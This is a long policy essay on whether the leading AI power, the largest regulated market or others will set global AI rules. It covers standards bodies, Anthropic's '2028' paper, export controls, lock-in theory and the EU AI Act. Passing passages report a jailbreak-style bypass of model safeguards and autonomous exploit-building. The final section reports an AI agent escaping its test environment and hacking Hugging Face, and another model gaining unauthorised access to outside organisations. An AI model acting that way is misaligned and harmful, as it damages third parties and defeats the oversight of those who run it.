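# Who sets the world's AI rules: technological leadership, US-China competition over standards, and the case for acting by 2028

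## What AI rules, standards and norms are, and who is ahead

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and shared expectations that shape how people build and use AI systems. Most of it is national, or regional in the European Union's case, but companies sell AI systems across much of the world. The United States and China, home to nearly all of the most capable models, both want other countries to adopt their AI rules and standards. Whether other countries will end up following the rules of the one that leads in AI is an open question, though many people in Washington treat it as settled.

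People debating who sets the world's AI rules use the words "rules" and "leads" loosely, and some of their disagreement is only about what the words mean.

### Rules, technical standards and norms

A rule is a binding requirement that a state or group of states imposes, such as a law or a licence condition. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU must meet certain requirements or face a fine, wherever the company is based.

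A technical standard is a written specification for how to build, test or manage a product or process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is among the best known for AI. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess a system's risks, what records they keep and how managers review the results. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. It does not set a level of accuracy or safety that a model must reach, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

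A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how states or companies should behave. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Zhipu, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai. The promise is not legally binding, but norms sometimes become law. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such plans.

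A de facto standard is one that prevails because most people use it, without a decision by any official body. One example is the format in which programmers send requests to OpenAI's models. Rival companies copied it so that customers could switch to them by changing a line or two of code, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek lets developers reach its models through OpenAI's own software kit. Standards like this benefit from what economists call a network effect, meaning that each user gains when more people use them. The result can be lock-in, where switching isn't worth the trouble even if something better comes along. But a technical standard can spread widely while spreading very little of its home country's law. DeepSeek adopted OpenAI's format without adopting any American rule about what a model may do.

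### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through one national body per country. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration represents China. The American institute also provides the secretariat for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, but the national bodies vote on them, and each body's vote counts equally, whatever the size of its country. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

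The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gives each member state one vote. Companies can join, and they write much of the text of its standards. Most of it is approved by consensus, but only governments can vote if a matter comes to a formal vote. A country with many diplomatic friends is therefore better placed in the ITU than in a body where engineers decide.

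Engineers decide on standards at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in New York. Depending on the project, either individual experts or member companies vote, and a standard needs 75% approval. At 3GPP, the partnership behind the 3G, 4G and 5G mobile standards, most delegates come from equipment makers, network operators and chip designers, and they vote only when they cannot reach consensus. Companies gain influence there by sending many capable engineers, year after year, with technology that other companies want to use.

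### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

None of these bodies can make anyone follow its standards, but a legislature can by referring to a standard in a law. Texas's AI act, which took effect in January 2026, shields a company that finds its own violation through an internal review if it has substantially followed the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or another recognised framework. The framework is still optional in Texas, but the act gives companies a legal reason to follow it. The EU's AI Act offers a stronger inducement, since a company that follows the official European standards for a requirement is presumed to have met it.

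Procurement can make a standard compulsory for suppliers without legislation. If a health ministry buys AI systems only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, any company that wants to sell to it, foreign or domestic, needs the certificate.

Trade law also puts some pressure on countries to follow international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which are compulsory product requirements. Where a relevant international standard exists or is about to be completed, WTO members must use it, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for their own regulations. They may depart from it if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, such as national security, preventing deception or protecting health and safety. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation pursues one of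 the objectives listed in the agreement and follows the international standard, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade.

In 2002 Peru used the provision to win a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one mainly European species although an international food standard let sellers use the name, with a qualifier, for others. For AI, the provision has some large gaps. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a car or medical scanner with AI inside than to a chatbot on a distant server, which looks more like a service. It doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international, and governments disagree about which ones do. A government can also cite national security as a reason to depart from an international standard. And because the WTO's appeals body has lacked a quorum since December 2019, a government that loses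 a case can stall the ruling by appealing. A country that gets its preferred text through ISO therefore has a head start in shaping other countries' laws, but probably no more than that.

### Four ways to be ahead

"Leading power" can mean the country with the most capable models, the most compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI), the largest market, or the most governments supporting its proposals. As of December 2026, no country is clearly ahead on all four.

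The United States leads in model capability. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, another American company. It is harder to say how far behind the Chinese models are, and estimates vary with the method.

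The most recent figures are for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the day when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat each major open-weight model's score on a common scale. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and lagged closed models by 177 days. The United States therefore leads in closed models but trails China by roughly three months in open-weight models, which a foreign ministry or start-up can run on its own machines.

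The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it rose to 93 only because another 29 days passed. Among earlier releases in Raschka's comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. It is hard to see a steady trend in these figures.

In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch AI's index that concentrates on cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The British government's AI Security Institute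 (AISI) tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, and estimated a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its earlier measurements. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on longer exercises.

A model half a year behind the leading ones can still be very capable. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each.

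Both the three-month and the six-to-seven-month estimates exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true American lead longer, unless Chinese labs are holding back just as much. The estimates also compare open models with closed ones, an imperfect stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies have closed models too. The stand-in seems tolerable because, in Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. An earlier Epoch AI comparison by country found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

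Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which mainly covers 2025, reaches a different conclusion, that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The disagreement may come partly from measuring the gap in points rather than months. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models were an average of four months, or 8 points, behind in early 2026. Eight points looks small when the leading models score above 150, but it is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

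A lead of three to seven months is short compared with the time it takes to make a rule. The EU needed more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law, and an ISO standard commonly takes about three. The leader would have to renew its lead several times to stay ahead for that long. American labs have kept renewing theirs since 2023, so their lead is both short and durable. People who stress only how short it is tend to reach very different conclusions from those who stress only how durable it is.

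The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the estimate comes from customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself. *Geopolitics of AI* also puts China's exposure to shocks in the chip supply at 2.7 times the American level. The shares are based on where the chips are, so they don't credit China with the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Despite the seven-to-one ratio in chips, the gap in models is only some months, which is a reason to measure compute and capability separately.

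The United States has the largest market measured by the size of its economy at market exchange rates, and China has the largest after adjusting for price differences between countries. But a market gives its government influence over foreign companies only if the government sets conditions for entry and the companies want to enter. China sets conditions for a market of 1.4 billion people, but the leading American labs do not offer their models there. The EU, with about 450 million people, is the largest economy with one general AI law covering its whole market, and the American labs do sell there. The EU therefore has the strongest position on market size, although it is well behind on the first two measures.

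China probably leads in diplomatic support, but this is the hardest area to measure, and nobody can say with confidence by how much. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an AI resolution from the United States with more than 120 co-sponsors, and then one from China with more than 140. Both passed without a vote, and each government backed the other's text, so we can infer little from the difference about which of them other countries would follow if they had to choose. China also hosted the governments that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

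### Four positions on who will set the rules

Anthropic argues that the countries ahead in AI technology can shape the rules for everyone else, a position in which it has an obvious commercial interest. Others think the largest regulated market has that power, because foreign companies would rather follow its law than lose its customers. A third group expects the rules to be set by whoever supplies the infrastructure on which developing countries run their AI and wins the support of most states in bodies where each has one vote. A fourth group thinks no single power can set global rules, because the large powers can reject one another's rules and other countries can adopt some from each.

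## The view that the technology leader will write the rules

People in the White House and at both leading American labs believe that the country ahead in AI technology will set the rules for everyone, though they don't all want the same policy. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Its main international proposal is for American companies to export the whole AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models, applications and standards, to any country willing to join an American-led alliance.

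On the day the plan came out, 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a programme for these exports. Companies form consortia and propose packages that combine hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each consortium names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it wants. The Commerce Department works with other agencies to choose among the proposals, and the winners can get diplomatic support, government loans and loan guarantees, but must still comply with export controls.

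OpenAI relies more on agreement between governments. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026), the company asked Washington to lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier models. The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests new models, and could build on a network that links it with similar bodies from nine other governments. According to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (Yildirim, 2026), the standards would cover how to measure a model's capabilities, assess its risks and judge whether its safeguards are good enough. They would not impose licensing or compulsory review before release, and each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. OpenAI also wants common definitions for AI incidents, both in testing and after release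 (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*).

OpenAI thinks the United States should lead because its AI industry is at the technical frontier and because it has a "privileged global network position" in finance, trade, defence and technology. In a June blueprint, OpenAI added that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in the *Financial Times* in July, proposing a US-led forum that would make American AI available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

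OpenAI has grown less sure that technological leadership is enough to set the rules. In an earlier letter to California's governor, it treated American standards as emerging global ones "by virtue of US leadership". But its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the United States cannot win on capability alone and needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad.

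### Anthropic's argument

The most detailed version of this view is in Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. Its argument starts with compute. For more than a decade, models have improved mostly because developers used more compute, and Anthropic expects the advantage to compound. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, find more efficient algorithms and use its current models to help develop the next ones. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls.

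Chinese labs are only months behind, which is odd if compute matters that much. Anthropic offers two explanations. The first is that Chinese labs get American chips anyway, by smuggling them or by renting them in other countries. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because American export law covers chip sales but not remote access. The second explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of collecting those answers through thousands of fake accounts.

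Both explanations are plausible, but they make the first premise hard to check, because nobody has seen how large the gap would be without smuggling, offshore rental and distillation. Anthropic writes only that it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Selling American AI to the whole world also makes distillation somewhat harder to stop, because every new market adds accounts to watch.

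If American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, Chinese labs won't match that year's models until 2029 or 2030, and Anthropic thinks democracies could use the interval to set rules and norms. It argues in part that a close rival pushes American companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would ease both problems. This is a decent reason to expect better American rules, but it doesn't explain why Brazil or Indonesia would adopt them. Even a two-year lead would also be shorter than the time the EU needed for its AI Act.

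Anthropic expects a commanding lead in AI to make the United States and its allies more attractive partners. As more countries adopt American AI, the market for it would grow, and so would the coalition that sets global norms. Talented researchers would keep moving to where the best work is happening, which would extend the lead further.

This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it treats customers as followers. In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025), who work at universities in Beijing, define technological leadership as setting rules and standards that other states choose to accept. They regard buying and copying as ordinary commerce. They point out that Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in the world for years, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe, who also won Olympic gold, gained that kind of influence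 later, as president of World Athletics. Toyota studied Ford's assembly line and brought in American machinery, but its aim was to beat the American carmakers. Fang and Zhang also ask why so many countries followed the United States in banning Huawei's equipment, even though China had the technology and the equipment was good and cheap.

The line between customers and followers is not always sharp, though. A government that runs its tax office on a foreign supplier's cloud has reasons to stay on good terms with the supplier's home country, whatever it thinks of that country's vision. The argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how purchases create dependence and how dependence leads governments to accept rules.

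Finally, Anthropic argues that with a long lead and a large coalition, Washington could press China to cooperate on AI governance and trade, and talks on AI safety would have the best prospects. The history of nuclear arms control is mixed evidence for this. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were roughly level. But they had agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in warheads. American and Chinese officials were already talking about AI in September 2026, when their countries' models were only months apart. Yildirim reports that the American side had proposed an emergency channel for each country to alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national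 security.

### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the one it hopes for, Washington has acted against smuggling, offshore access and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further ahead. A few labs, all American, build the most capable systems. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies can compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Defenders in democracies use the best models to secure their networks against Chinese hackers. Beijing has more reason to cooperate, and democracies set the norms.

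In the other version, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Beijing has adopted them in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States has, and its hackers have got into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba have built data centres worldwide, especially in poorer countries. These run on older chips, which China can spare because it meets demand at home with American chips that its companies have bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad. The models are second-tier, but they are cheap and good enough for many customers. Beijing gains great influence over the countries that depend on them, and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

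The United States has the better models in both scenarios. Anthropic's introduction mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they are still behind. The scenarios differ in the size of the American lead and in who supplies everyone else. So even on Anthropic's account, a lead of a few months, which is roughly what the United States has now, doesn't settle who writes the rules. In both scenarios other countries matter as markets or allies, and none of them passes an AI law that an American company has to obey.

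### Network effects and lock-in

When Anthropic urges Washington to promote exports, it writes of "locking in" American infrastructure before Chinese suppliers can gain a foothold. The economic theory behind this goes back to the 1980s. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied products with network effects. Buyers of such a product have to guess what other buyers will do, and the market can settle on different products depending on what people expect. A simple version of the idea is:

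payoff = quality + b × users

Here b is the value that each user gets from every additional thousand users. In an invented case, b is 0.5, an established system has a quality of 50 and 30 thousand users, and a newcomer has a quality of 60 and no users. The established system is worth 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 to the next buyer and the newcomer is worth 60, so the buyer picks the established system despite its lower quality. The newcomer's ten extra points of quality can make up for a deficit of 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 thousand users, so it loses to a rival with a larger lead.

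W. Brian Arthur showed how such a lead can come about by luck in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two kinds of buyer, each preferring a different one of two technologies, arrive one at a time in random order. At first they all choose the one they prefer. But eventually a run of buyers of one kind puts their technology so far ahead that the other kind choose it too, and from then on everyone does. The winner need not be the better technology. People who want Washington to act early on exports are in effect hoping to influence the first buyers.

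The result is much weaker if the two systems can work together. Suppose a cheap converter gives the newcomer's users 80% of the benefit of the established network. That adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 12 points, so the newcomer is worth 72 and wins. If the converter works equally well in both directions, the established system needs a lead of more than 100,000 users, instead of 20,000, to hold off a rival that is ten points better. With a perfect converter, no lead is big enough. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility for this reason, while firms with small ones tend to want it.

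Easy switching also helps the newcomer. If all 30 thousand users moved together, each would get 60 + 15 = 75 points instead of 65. They stay because moving is hard or because nobody wants to move alone. They are right to stay if each would lose more than ten points in the move. If the loss is only one or two points, a large customer such as a government can start the migration, or people can use both systems for a while.

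Network effects are probably weak for AI models themselves. A hospital's chatbot doesn't become much more useful because another hospital has bought the same one, and customers can often change models with little work because rival labs copied OpenAI's request format. Network effects look stronger for chip software and for the protocols that connect AI agents with other programs, because tools and trained staff accumulate around the popular choice. A lead in models therefore gives less protection than talk of lock-in suggests, and a country could be locked into American chips while running Chinese models on them under its own laws.

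### Chips with conditions attached

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a more direct kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). In many global networks, most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what other countries are doing (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. In 2012 the EU, under pressure from Washington, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman add that a state also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub.

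The United States' lead in advanced AI chips helps it set conditions on their sale abroad. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, but American law claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Buyers in many countries therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department, which can attach conditions. In November 2025 it let G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided they met American security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, with conditions that included testing in the United States and a cap at half the number sold to American customers.

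Conditions on chip exports are the clearest way for a technology leader to extend its rules abroad. They require no treaty or vote, and a buyer who breaks them risks losing the next shipment. But the conditions have mostly been about who may use the chips and how to keep them secure. They don't cover whether a government may use AI to score its citizens or what a developer must test before releasing a model. Washington could add such terms, but each new demand would make Huawei's chips slightly more attractive. The Biden administration wrote a far broader licensing scheme in January 2025, with caps on chip sales to most countries and easier access for companies that met American security requirements. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

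Export controls also conflict with the logic of network effects. A country that wants everyone to depend on its technology should sell to everyone, including its rival. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made roughly this case in July 2025, arguing for selling China enough chips to keep its developers reliant on American technology. Anthropic wants to withhold them. Critics of the controls warn that they push China to build its own chip industry, which would end American leverage. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that Chinese companies still can't make enough advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory. The figures for Huawei support Anthropic's position for the next year or two, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s, which also matter to a state that wants its rules to last.

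### Which American rules other countries could adopt

Even if the United States had the long lead, the foreign customers and the leverage, it would still need rules to offer. Anthropic writes repeatedly that democracies should set "rules and norms" that make AI safe and protect civil liberties. It doesn't name any rule, or say whether other countries would adopt it through a treaty, a standards body or a sales contract.

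The main federal commitments on frontier AI are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), each company should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and stop its models from launching cyberattacks, a team to run those controls, an external auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Microsoft and Amazon, which sell a great deal of AI computing abroad, did not sign.

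The Accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A foreign legislator could copy the arrangement of team, auditor and board committee, but would have to add the penalties and most of the substance.

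The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was still confidential in early September, so other countries could hardly adopt it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter urging the president to release the framework (ARI, 2026).

Congress could change this, but it hasn't yet. By early December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in mid-2027,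 those measures would not take effect until around the end of 2028.

The White House (2026) has proposed a lighter national framework that would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws. The binding American rules closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI describe are state laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at developers of frontier models. Lehane hopes that more states will copy these laws until Congress turns them into national law. If the White House framework takes effect, it could override them before other countries have had much chance to copy them.

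The US government also says it doesn't want international bodies to set global AI rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In New Delhi the following February, where he was partly promoting American AI exports, he again rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). OpenAI's plan for voluntary standards might be compatible with this position because governments could ignore them, but a body with authority over national governments would not be.

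The administration does promote its own norm that governments should regulate AI lightly and sector by sector. The declaration from the New Delhi summit stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk found consistent with the administration's positions. In September 2026 all the G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding American-backed framework that encourages sector-specific regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies. This is some success in spreading the norm, but the norm is easy to accept because it requires less of governments and any of them can abandon it later without losing access to anything.

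### Company practice without a statute

The companies making this argument stand to gain from it. Anthropic asks Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, stop them from learning from its models and promote American AI abroad. OpenAI prefers technical standards to licences, and in June it sent Washington a plan for federal law to override state law. A review from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer offering a full framework while Washington was still searching for one. Curi also expects industry recommendations to weigh heavily in how the United States approaches China on AI risk. Self-interest doesn't make the companies wrong, and some of their requests would cost them money. Lehane supports mandatory national rules and says that development should slow down if safety requires it.

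Supporters of this view also argue that company practice can spread without a statute, which is a good reply to the complaint that the United States has no federal rules to export. A model refuses the same requests in Nairobi as in San Francisco, so a country that adopts American models also adopts American companies' decisions about what AI should refuse to do. Those decisions can differ a lot from Chinese ones. In CAISI tests that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Lehane says that OpenAI will work on industry standards with other labs "with or without government support", and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, an effort to create a shared technical language that could help institutions in different countries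 trust each other's safety work.

Published safety plans are the best example so far. Anthropic released the first prominent one in September 2023, setting out what it would do if its models became dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Companies made similar promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Without any action by Congress, a practice that began at one American lab had become an international norm in about eight months.

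American labs came up with the practice of writing these plans, but a company can rewrite its own plan whenever it likes. The practice gained legal force through California's 2025 law and a similar requirement in the code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. American labs have signed that code.

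## The view that the largest regulated market will set the rules

The American labs signed the EU's code even though no European lab makes models as capable as theirs. This fits the view that rules spread from large markets with strict regulators, whoever builds the best technology. A company that wants European customers has to obey European law wherever its engineers work, and it may find it easiest to obey the same law everywhere.

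### From California's cars to the Brussels effect

Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the national ones and let other states copy them. Carmakers wouldn't give up such a large market, so they built cleaner cars for it. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere and some reason to support them, since the limits would hurt rivals that had not yet paid. German carmakers that exported to California backed stricter limits in Europe in the 1980s.

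Later studies of the effect disagree. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with strict emission limits tend to have stricter limits at home. *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined American states' spending on pollution control of all kinds between 1977 and 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. One possible reason is that California can set limits for any car sold there, wherever it is made, but cannot regulate the smoke from a factory in Ohio. If so, a strict market spreads rules about products more easily than rules about how companies make them. That matters for AI because much of what governments want to regulate happens inside the lab.

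Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. She expanded the argument into a book in 2020. She sets five conditions for a market's rules to spread this way. The market must be so large that companies won't give it up. The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the looser ones as well. They must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, who mostly keep shopping in Europe, rather than investors' money. Finally, making a separate product for each market must be impractical or not worth the cost.

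Researchers call it the de facto Brussels effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide even though no other country requires it, and the de jure effect when governments copy EU rules into their own law. Either can happen without the other. For example, a company might apply an EU rule in Kenya for years without Kenyan law requiring it, and then stop. A government might also copy a European law but never enforce it.

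### One version or two

A company facing a new EU rule has to decide whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU market is worth 100 million euros to the company and that changing the product to meet the rule costs 40 million. A separate EU version would cost a further 30 million, while applying the rule everywhere would cost a further 20 million. The company stays and sells the compliant version everywhere, so the rule spreads beyond the EU. If those last two costs were swapped, it would sell the compliant version only in the EU. If changing the product cost 90 million instead of 40, the company would leave, because even the cheaper option would bring the total to 110 million.

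Some rules in a European law may spread beyond Europe while others in the same law don't. A company can easily show a "made with AI" label to Europeans only. But following a rule about training data only in Europe might require the company to train two models. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call this "early forking" in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They expect rules that would require it to spread more readily, provided that applying them everywhere doesn't put off too many customers outside Europe.

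### The data protection precedent

Supporters of this view usually point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the right both to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites and found that after the law took effect, websites, including those the GDPR did not bind, cut their contact with outside technology suppliers such as advertising trackers.

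Not every company extended the rules. Microsoft offered the main GDPR rights to consumers worldwide, but Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, where the GDPR would not cover them. The *Los Angeles Times* blocked European readers. These responses to the GDPR match the three outcomes in the example above.

Governments copied the law too. Siegmann and Anderljung count six countries that had already adopted similar rules, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. China's 2021 privacy law gives citizens comparable protection against companies, though not against the state. It is harder to say how much of the spread the EU caused. Some scholars credit an older treaty from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, because the treaty influenced the EU's first privacy law.

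The GDPR also gave other governments an incentive to adopt similar laws. Personal data can flow freely from the EU only to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate, so Japan had a commercial reason to move closer to European law. The AI Act doesn't offer easier access to the EU market in return for a similar law, so fewer governments will probably copy it than copied the GDPR.

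### The AI Act as it stands

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they built them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. For the most capable models, a company must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

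The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

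The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). Meta has since accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-made content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*).

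No Chinese company is on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, but a lab that publishes its weights for free and earns little in Europe has less to lose from a fine or a ban. Even after a ban, people could keep running copies of the model they had already downloaded. Bradford's conditions apply to sellers who want revenue from the regulated market, so they fit OpenAI much better than Moonshot.

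### The first enforcement cases

The Commission had sent its first known requests for information to selected developers by early September. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after AI agents from both companies hacked outside organisations in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged them insufficient.

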